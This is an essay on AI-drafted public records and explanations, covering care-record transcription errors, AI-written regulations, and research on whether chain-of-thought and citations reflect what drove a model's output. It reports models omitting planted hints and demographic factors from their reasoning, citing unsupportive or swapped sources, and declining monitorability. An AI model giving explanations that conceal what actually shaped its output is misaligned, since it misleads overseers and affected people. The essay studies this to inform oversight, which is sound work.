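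The institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). Most interviewees were social workers. The rest were managers and specialists from industry and universities, as researcher Oliver Bruff explained in a CELCIS webinar (*What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, transcript). Almost everyone reported some benefit. Some social workers halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Several said they paid better attention to children and families because they no longer had to take notes.

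They had also caught serious errors. Parker mentions "gibberish" in place of names and false reports of suicidal ideation. A false report like that could affect how the next social worker treats a family, or turn up in court proceedings. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a charity's briefing, goes further and says that erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation have appeared in official records, whereas an error that a social worker deletes from a draft does no harm to the file. Bruff did tell the webinar that interviewees had described bias and invented content in care records. The study can't show how often this happens, because interviewees could describe only the errors that somebody had noticed.

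Some social workers spent a few minutes reviewing a draft, and others spent hours. Some used the tools only to transcribe, while others also had them summarise. Two notes in the same format, each with a social worker's name at the bottom, may therefore have had very different amounts of human attention, and nothing on the page would show which had more. Councils also collect little evidence that would help. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that reviewed the study, lists among the main findings that local authorities evaluate the tools for efficiency and not for their effect on people who receive care.

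Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, gave a much more favourable account at the same CELCIS webinar. He said staff in his pilot saved up to nine hours a week, and he believes that adults who ask to see their childhood files will now find fuller ones. His department requires staff to edit every note and take ownership of it before copying it into the case system. First-line managers then check that records are personal to the child and don't look AI-generated. These steps probably improve the notes, but they also remove clues that might prompt a later reader to check a passage more carefully, unless the department keeps the draft and marks which text came from the tool.

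Interviews with 39 people can't establish an error rate, and AI drafts should be compared with the notes an overworked social worker would otherwise type from memory. Parker accepts that the drafts may prove as good or better if staff use them responsibly. But a social worker who typed her own notes knew which parts she remembered clearly. If she approves an AI draft several days after a visit, she may not be able to tell what the family said from what the model added.

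### Drafting the reasons for a rule

The US Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to write federal regulations, according to a January 2026 ProPublica report based on internal records and interviews with six staff members. The department's general counsel told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing.

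Federal agencies explain their reasons for a rule in its preamble. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) points out that courts can set aside a rule that the agency has not reasonably explained. One staff member recalled a presenter dismissing most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". He then typed a topic suggested by the audience into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. Another person recalled that it appeared to lack the text of the rule itself, which would mean Gemini had written an explanation for a decision that nobody had made.

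An official who has already made a decision can ask a model for a preamble and get polished reasons that played no part in it. The usual worry about briefs concerns an earlier stage, when a caseworker who reads a summary may decide on incomplete information. Lawyers and speechwriters have always been able to write after-the-fact reasons for their superiors, but a model does it much faster, and without a junior lawyer who might struggle with the argument and report that it doesn't work.

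Very little is known about what records the department keeps. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published. ProPublica did not identify the rule, and neither it nor Ascher, a lawyer who works on administrative law, describes any arrangement for preserving prompts, drafts or edits. Ascher urges advocates to press the department to disclose whether it used AI for each rule. Without disclosure, readers of a published preamble couldn't tell whether experts had worked out its reasoning or only proofread it.

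The evidence is also more about intentions than practice. The department did not respond to ProPublica. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted its claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing. But other agencies are moving in a similar direction. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and can draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay on a Harvard law journals site.

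Irish government departments have mostly set tighter limits, according to ministers' answers collected by The Irish Times. The Department of Agriculture does not permit AI for policy documents, speeches or other official documents. Finance allows it only as an aid, and not to generate memos for government or answers to parliamentary questions. Transport also bars it from drafting answers to parliamentary questions, but lets it produce first drafts of some official documents, which staff review, edit and approve.

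Most of these policies rely on human oversight, which leaves no record unless someone writes down what they checked. The Department of Children's rule is more useful to a later reader because it requires staff to disclose when they have used AI to generate content. Enterprise tells staff to be transparent about any significant use. An auditor who saw even a one-line disclosure would know to ask for the prompt and the first draft.

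### Which errors a reader can find

The best-known failures of AI in official documents involve invented references. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in late April 2026 after a civil rights group reported that at least six of the draft's 67 sources did not exist, according to iAfrica. The consulting firm Deloitte admitted that generative AI had introduced errors into the footnotes and reference list of a report for the Australian government. The firm also had to correct false citations in a 526-page healthcare report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

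Outsiders found many of these errors without seeing any logs or prompts, because anyone can check whether a cited source exists. Other errors are much harder to find.

| Error | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Citation of a work that does not exist | A library catalogue or a web search |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The cited source |
| False statement without a reference | The underlying file, and time to search it |
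| Important fact left out | The underlying file, and enough knowledge of the case to see that the fact mattered |
| Slight bias across many documents | Many documents together with their sources |

The asylum summaries in the pilot had no references, which ruled out invented ones but left readers no quick way to check any sentence. References would make false statements easier to find but wouldn't help readers find omissions, because a summary can't cite a passage it leaves out. Parker makes a similar point about care records, where a social worker may find persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plain mistake.

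Public scandals are therefore a poor guide to how often each kind of error occurs. Journalists and academics report the mistakes they can check, and they can expose an invented journal article in minutes. To find a fact missing from the summary of an asylum interview, someone with the transcript has to look for it. The applicant would know what to look for but doesn't know the summary exists.

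## Does the AI's own explanation show why the brief says what it says?

Someone who can't compare a brief with everything it was based on may turn to the tool's own explanation. Many current models supply one automatically. These reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In the invented bridge example, the chain of thought might include the crack, the apparently steady strain readings, a calculation of how much a weight limit would reduce the load, and a decision to recommend one. Vendors of the newest models often show users only a summary of these steps. The engineer could also ask afterwards why the brief recommends a weight limit, and the model would then write a new answer.

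Both kinds of explanation are further text from the same word-by-word process that wrote the brief, and that process doesn't show which parts of the input mattered most. A chain of thought can affect the brief because it becomes part of the input from which the model writes it, while an explanation written afterwards can't. But the input also includes the engineer's request, the retrieved documents and the hidden instructions, and any of them can shape the brief without appearing in the chain of thought.

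In the invented example, the brief may recommend a weight limit mainly because the engineer asked for one. If so, a chain of thought that discusses only steel and traffic could still be good engineering, and therefore useful as a justification. But it would score badly on faithfulness, the degree to which a model's explanation reflects what determined its output.

### Planting a cause

Researchers usually can't observe what determined an output, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They added biasing features to their prompts, such as an answer attributed to a supposed expert. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them.

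A tester asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. The tester keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. For each of these, the tester, or more often a second model, checks whether the model gave the hint as a reason in its chain of thought.

Suppose a tester has 200 invented bridge cases in which closure is the right recommendation, and the tool recommends closure in all of them. The tester then adds one sentence to each request: "The chief engineer thinks a weight limit will do." The tool now recommends a weight limit in 50 cases, and in 20 of those the chain of thought mentions the chief engineer's opinion. The faithfulness score counts only the cases where the added sentence changed the recommendation, so it is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In the other 30 of those 50 cases, the file would contain a plausible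 engineering argument for a weight limit but no mention of the opinion that led the tool to recommend it.

*CRoS* (2026) uses the same fraction but makes its questions open-ended, so that a model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by guessing. Chance matters because an answer can change even when the request doesn't, as the repeated runs of workplace assistants showed.

The best-known figures come from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young describes it, they inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard tests of academic knowledge. When a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average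 than those that acknowledged it, so a reader shouldn't take length as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

### What later tests found

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions from the same two sources. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not reliably higher for larger models. It also depended heavily on the type of hint.

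| Hint | Share of switched answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

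The two hints with the lowest rates are the most like what ordinary requests for briefs contain. Many requests mention what a senior colleague thinks or what last year's brief concluded, while few contain a stolen answer key. If the pattern carries over to briefs, a chain of thought is least likely to disclose the influences an auditor would most expect to find.

These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The scoring method also makes a large difference, even on identical transcripts. Young's main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while his second method began with a keyword search and accepted any match. The second method raised the overall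 rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so it is misleading to quote it as a fixed property of the model.

Tests with wrong hints may also make explanations look more complete than they are in normal use. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of puzzle, but it may be relevant to briefs because most of what people add to a request for a brief is meant to help.

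It also matters which text the employer saves. Using a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the visible answers. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of these cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but brevity could explain much of it, since his prompts told the models to select exactly one answer. Either way, a county that keeps the brief and discards the chain of thought would usually discard the only text that mentions the chief engineer.

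### Decisions about people

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks closer to casework than exam questions with planted answers. They had seven models decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. They wrote pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. They then looked for factors that shifted decisions in a consistent direction but that the model rarely gave as a reason. They set the cut-off for "rarely" at 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed, and didn't count merely repeating a fact from the application as giving it as a reason.

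One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

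Most of the effects were small, around three to five points in hiring, and about a third of the confidence intervals included zero. The loan applications were synthetic. The researchers excluded many other combinations of model and factor because the reasoning cited the factor too often. But the loan example shows why a later reader can't find such an influence in a single file. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, and detecting the problem requires running the same case twice with one detail changed.

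Models can also misjudge their sources before they write any reasoning. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with reasoning mode on and off. The models gave more weight to material that sounded methodical, but impossible statistics influenced them about as much as valid ones. Turning reasoning on did not correct this in any of the four. If a consultant's report on the invented bridge gave an impossible strain figure in confident technical language, the brief might rely on it, and even long reasoning might not expose the mistake.

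Newer models won't necessarily be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect problems from a model's reasoning, is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a huge calculation has to omit something. A chain of thought might describe real steps towards the answer but leave out one influence. On their view, the hint test measures whether an explanation includes a known influence, which is useful but narrower than faithfulness.

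Zaman and Srivastava tried other tests on explanations that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered to it. In many settings more than a fifth of the supposedly unfaithful explanations passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. Zaman and Srivastava also generated many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor reached almost 90% for one small model, though it stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference for these small models.

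Their third experiment separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the model's written reasoning. They gave the model the original question without the hint, but with the reasoning it had written when the hint was there. Any rise in the probability of the hinted answer must then have come through the reasoning. In the bridge example, with invented numbers, suppose the tool gives a weight limit a probability of 20% with its original reasoning. The tester swaps in the reasoning the tool wrote after receiving the chief engineer's opinion, which doesn't mention him, and leaves out the opinion itself. If the probability rises to 45%, his opinion added 25 percentage points through the reasoning. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found this kind of effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions.

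This evidence has weaknesses. When the judging model classified an explanation as mentioning the hint, it was right only 36% of the time. The researchers reran two of their tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. Most of the work used small models, although they repeated parts of it on two larger ones.

Zaman and Srivastava argue persuasively that a chain of thought can be part of how a model reaches its answer, rather than a story added afterwards. That matters to anyone monitoring a model, but it helps the outsider with a file much less. An explanation that is accurate but leaves out the chief engineer's opinion will still mislead her about why the brief recommended a weight limit. She also has at most one explanation from the day of the decision, not 16, and can't tell what it omits.

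The case for keeping the reasoning is stronger for tasks that a model can't do in a single step. Arcuschin and colleagues cite Emmons and others, who argue that on sufficiently complex tasks the written steps are necessary to the result. If the tool calculates the load on the damaged girder in eight stages, each using the figure from the one before, an engineer can follow the figures and find the stage that went wrong. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that necessary steps may not include everything the model used. The eight stages might be correct even if the wording of the request partly influenced the choice of traffic forecast at the start.

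For calculations, Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a small computer program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program is therefore an accurate record of how the tool reached its result, and anyone who keeps it can run it again. The method doesn't work for questions that nobody can express as code, such as how much inconvenience to hauliers is acceptable.

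### Citations as explanations

A citation implies that the source supports the sentence and that the sentence came from the source, but either can be false. It seems like firmer evidence than a chain of thought because it points to something outside the model.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. A model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model didn't use the document to produce the answer. It might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the city's name appears there.

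*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured how easily a citation can shift in this way. The researchers gave a small model five passages and had it answer a question, citing a passage after every sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of an old Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead.

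Citations followed the planted words 14.0% of the time on one set of questions with Wikipedia sources, 14.8% and 9.1% on two others, and 2.9% on a set with web sources. Khan and Bhuyan describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the figure measures how often a small model's citations follow deliberately planted words, not how often citations mislead in normal use. Three versions of the model with extra training in searching and answering did no better overall, which is unsurprising because that training rewarded correct answers, not faithful citations.

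For many purposes, readers don't need a faithful account of how the model wrote a claim if they can check the claim against its source. If the invented brief gives the crack's length and cites page 3 of the inspection report, a reader can open page 3 and look. If the figure is there, the reader has good grounds for accepting it.

The more serious problem is that the cited source often doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models as research assistants with web search. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the specific claim. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks on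 a few links and sees pages on the right topic could therefore be far too confident in the claims.

The models' citations supported fewer of their claims when they searched more. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make two calls to its search tools, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims, compared with 17% at 150 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different sources as they gather more material. If so, long briefs with many references may need the most checking, even though they look the best documented.

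The test was strict, however. A judging model marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, a stricter standard than many human authors would commit to. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the model's judgements. Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% for commercial research tools on one benchmark, and a best score of 65% for citation quality on another. None of these tests directly measured a workplace assistant restricted to an employer's documents. The assistant that Gupta and colleagues tested is closer to that, and 82.9% of its claims were supported. The county couldn't assume that its own rate would match any of these, but all of them are low enough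 that someone should check the citations on which a decision depends.

### What an explanation adds to the file

Of the six questions, a model's explanation helps most with the one about the brief's stated reasons. A later engineer can test the argument in the explanation, starting with its citations, but the explanation doesn't establish what caused the recommendation.

The AI's explanation can help somewhat with omissions and options. A saved chain of thought might show why the tool in the invented example set aside five of the documents it retrieved, and that it considered and rejected closure. But it can't mention the inspection memo, which the search never returned. A document or option that appears in the reasoning is a useful lead, but an outsider can't conclude that an absent one had no influence.

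On what the decision-maker knew, an explanation adds little to the retrieval log, and it contributes nothing on who decided.

A model may write that it would recommend closure if the crack passed a certain length. The county can test this by running the request again with a longer crack, as long as it still has access to the same model and documents. The result would show how crack length affects the tool's recommendation, but not whether a longer crack would have changed the decision, since the engineer might have kept the bridge open anyway.

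## Do the reasons a decision-maker signs show why they decided?

In the invented bridge example, only the engineer could tell the county what would have changed her mind. Psychologists were testing accounts like hers decades before anyone tested a model's chain of thought the same way, by planting influences on people's decisions and checking whether they mentioned them. Even so, people tend to trust a decision-maker's account more than a model's explanation, because the person made the decision and ought to know why.

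### What people know about their own choices

The classic collection of these tests is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly about position, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

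In another test, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

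Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, without observing their own thinking. These explanations are therefore right when the real cause is also an obvious one. To a bridge engineer, the crack and the load calculation are obvious causes of her decision, but the recommendation's placement in the brief's first line is not. She would probably cite the crack and the calculation even if the placement had swayed her.

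These studies show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often they are. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although they add that they were poor at predicting which influences would have an effect.

More recent research has found introspection more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.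 About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. Participants were less accurate about their method, such as whether they had weighed everything or taken a shortcut.

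The two sets of findings are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes printed on the screen, which participants knew were relevant, whereas Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that few people would think of as reasons. The engineer may know well how she balanced crack length against traffic and not realize that the layout of the brief affected her. She also decided about this bridge once, not 100 times, so nobody can check her account by fitting a model to her choices.

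### Defending a choice that someone else made

People can also give sincere reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even including swaps that participants claimed to have noticed only when interviewed afterwards, the researchers put detection at no more than 26%.

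Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations given after a swap as detailed, emotional and certain as those given for real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had. Others fitted only the original choice. For example, one person holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile. This suggests that not all the explanations were invented on the spot.

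Choosing between faces has no serious consequences, and an engineer who had decided to close a bridge would certainly notice if the form ordered it to stay open. She might be much slower to notice that the draft gives a different reason from the one she had in mind. If a colleague asked her a month later why she closed the bridge, she could well defend the draft's reason with complete conviction.

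### After the outcome is known

Accounts become even less reliable with time, particularly once people know the outcome. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, gave students short descriptions of little-known events, including an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same description, but each was told that a different one of the outcomes had occurred. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

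In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know. He also describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, if they thought an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

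FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failed ones. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect. It repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, as an investigator or a witness has to. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures.

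Hindsight can distort the reader's judgement as well as the engineer's memory. Fischhoff found that knowing the outcome changed which facts people considered important. Someone who opens the invented bridge file after the crack has grown will probably see the missing inspection memo as its most important page. On the day of the decision, the memo was one poor scan among 40 documents, and an engineer who had read it might reasonably have given it little weight.

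A note written at the time of the decision, and before its outcome was known, protects against this. It helps less with the problem Nisbett and Wilson identified, because an engineer can name a plausible but wrong cause within a minute of signing.

### Two timelines, one file

All these difficulties existed before AI, but a drafting tool adds a complete set of reasons that the decision-maker didn't have to think of. She may adopt the draft's reasons, or she may decide first and then ask the tool to justify her decision. These two invented timelines for the bridge show how either order can produce the same file.

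| Time | She decides after reading | She decides before asking |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40 | She reads the inspector's report and has no firm view | She reads the report, remembers the complaints about the last closure and decides to keep the bridge open |
| 9:14 | She asks the tool to summarise the bridge's condition and propose a weight limit that would let it stay open, to find out whether a safe limit exists | She makes the same request, word for word, because she needs reasons for the file |
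| 9:15 | The tool produces the brief | The tool produces the same brief |
| 9:20 to 9:50 | She reads the brief and finds it convincing | She checks that the brief supports her decision |
| 9:52 | She clicks "approve" | She clicks "approve" |

The request, the brief, the approval and all the times in the log are the same in both timelines. The brief's reasons may well have caused the decision in the first timeline, but they can't have in the second, because she had already decided. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need evidence from before 9:14, such as an email in which she mentions what she intends to do.

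The engineer in the second timeline needn't be dishonest. She may find the brief's argument better than her own and be glad to adopt it. A year later, she may sincerely remember that it persuaded her.

### How a writing assistant changes the writer

Many decisions probably fall between these timelines, where the decision-maker starts with a partial view and works out the rest while drafting. Several experiments have tested how an AI assistant affects people's opinions in that situation.

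Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction.

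Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect on their posts remained among people who spent four to six minutes on the task, so most were not simply accepting text to finish sooner. They also rarely noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose own view matched the assistant's thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

The experiment had a single topic, a strongly biased assistant and a survey taken minutes after writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in opinion was probably temporary. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, that covered several topics. These included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social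 issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and Scientific American reported that this happened even among people who used none of its text. If that also holds for briefs, an engineer who deletes a suggestion may still be influenced by it, and a log of the text she accepted would not record that influence.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests how an AI assistant influences what people write. The researchers replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had finished forming their own ideas, so they judged the suggestion instead. Topics that the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that people had accepted directly. The writers still felt in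 full control because they could edit the text. Officials who say they remain responsible for an AI-assisted text may feel the same, but that feeling is poor evidence of where the ideas came from.

People also sign drafts that sound more certain than they feel. In the main experiment in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. A model then produced another version of each paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their view. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In more than half of those cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better.

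Separate readers rated the people behind the AI versions 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The increase was 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure and 2.6 for those who already sounded confident. In a follow-up experiment, warning people about such distortions did not reliably change how often they edited the AI text or preferred it. An outsider therefore can't judge how certain a signatory was from the tone of a signed brief, and doubts are most likely to disappear from the briefs of people who had the most.

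These participants were expressing opinions online, not making decisions in their own profession. An engineer may resist a bad suggestion about girders better than a member of the public resists one about social media. But the participants in the last study had an advantage that she lacks, since they had already written down their own view before they saw the model's version. (Whether a finished recommendation also pulls the decision itself towards it is a separate question about anchoring.)

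### How courts treat late and borrowed reasons

Judges were dealing with reasons that came too late, or from somebody else, long before language models existed. The leading American case on late reasons is *SEC v. Chenery*. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the SEC refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders. The SEC relied on what it took to be settled court rulings on managers' duties. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those rulings did not support the order. By then the SEC had offered a different defence, based on its own experience of such reorganisations, but the Court would judge the order only on the grounds on which the SEC had acted.

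The SEC reconsidered, made essentially the same decision and this time gave reasons drawn from its own expertise. In 1947 the Court upheld the new decision. The justices cared about who had exercised the power that Congress gave the agency, and whether the agency took responsibility for its reasons. They didn't require proof that the new reasons had caused the commissioners to reach the same result again.

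The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996). A man who had left Greece with his family applied for housing as a homeless person and said that relatives there had harassed them. The council refused, writing that it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. After the man challenged the refusal, a council officer gave evidence that he had accepted the family's account but thought they could reasonably have stayed in Greece. The court would not let the council replace its reasons and quashed the decision. It said that late evidence should generally clarify or confirm the original reasons, not fundamentally alter or contradict them.

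Neither rule assumes that officials lie. Someone defending a decision has an incentive to find a better reason for it, and a court usually cannot check whether that reason existed at the time. The experiments on choice and hindsight add to the case for caution because they suggest that even the official may not know whether it did.

Courts have been more willing to accept reasons drafted by someone else than reasons given after the decision. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman said that a North Carolina city had rejected her for a job because of her sex. The trial judge decided in her favour, set out his main findings in a short memorandum and asked her lawyer to draft fuller ones. The appeal court distrusted the fuller findings, partly because her lawyer had drafted them. The Supreme Court disagreed, and held that findings count as the judge's own even if he adopts a party's draft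 word for word. It still criticised the practice, and warned that lawyers may exaggerate when they already know they have won.

The details of the case explain much of the Court's tolerance. The judge had written down his own conclusions before anyone drafted the long version. He gave the city the draft and received detailed objections. His final text differed considerably from the lawyer's draft, and an appeal court could compare every finding with the trial record. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), the English Court of Appeal likewise let a judgment stand although about 94% of its words came from the winning side's closing submissions. But it strongly criticised the judge, because copying on that scale made it hard for the losing side to see that he had considered its arguments.

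An AI-written brief has one advantage over the draft in *Anderson*, because the tool is not a party to the dispute and does not benefit from the outcome. But in the invented example, the engineer wrote no memorandum of her own before the tool produced its draft, and the haulier had no chance to object. If the engineer also made no substantive changes, almost every feature that reassured the Supreme Court would be missing.

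The rule against late reasons wouldn't apply to the second timeline either. Courts generally compare the reasons in a decision with those offered after it, and here the brief was finished before she clicked "approve", though after she had privately decided at 8:40.

American courts don't normally question officials about their private thinking, though they make an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, calling it contrived. The Commerce Secretary had said he was responding to a request from the Justice Department, which wanted the data to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since he took office, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it.

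That was a real case of deciding first and finding reasons later. It came to light because the Secretary's staff had to write to other departments for help, and their messages survived. An official who gets a justification from a language model doesn't need anyone else's help. The only trace may be a prompt, and as the timelines show, that prompt could look innocent.

### Is a good justification enough?

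There is a serious case for not asking what caused a decision. If nobody can reliably report the causes of their own choices, every decision would fail a standard that required it, including those made without AI. But other people can test a justification, and the engineer commits herself to hers by signing it. The haulier then has a definite argument to challenge, and if she closes a similar bridge next month, the county can ask her what was different.

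A sound argument also remains sound wherever it came from. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had one of his best-known ideas as he stepped onto an omnibus and could not say what had prompted it. Mathematicians accept the result because they can check it. On this view, the law has been right to require reasons that the responsible person endorses and that withstand challenge, rather than an account of the thinking that led to her decision.

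This argument is persuasive where facts and rules leave little choice. If the calculation shows that the hypothetical bridge can safely carry seven tonnes, it hardly matters what the engineer was thinking when she signed.

This argument is much less persuasive when several decisions would be defensible, because a tool can supply a respectable case for whichever one the official prefers. In the loan example from Arcuschin and colleagues, either explanation would probably have survived a challenge, although neither mentioned the religious affiliation that had changed the decision.

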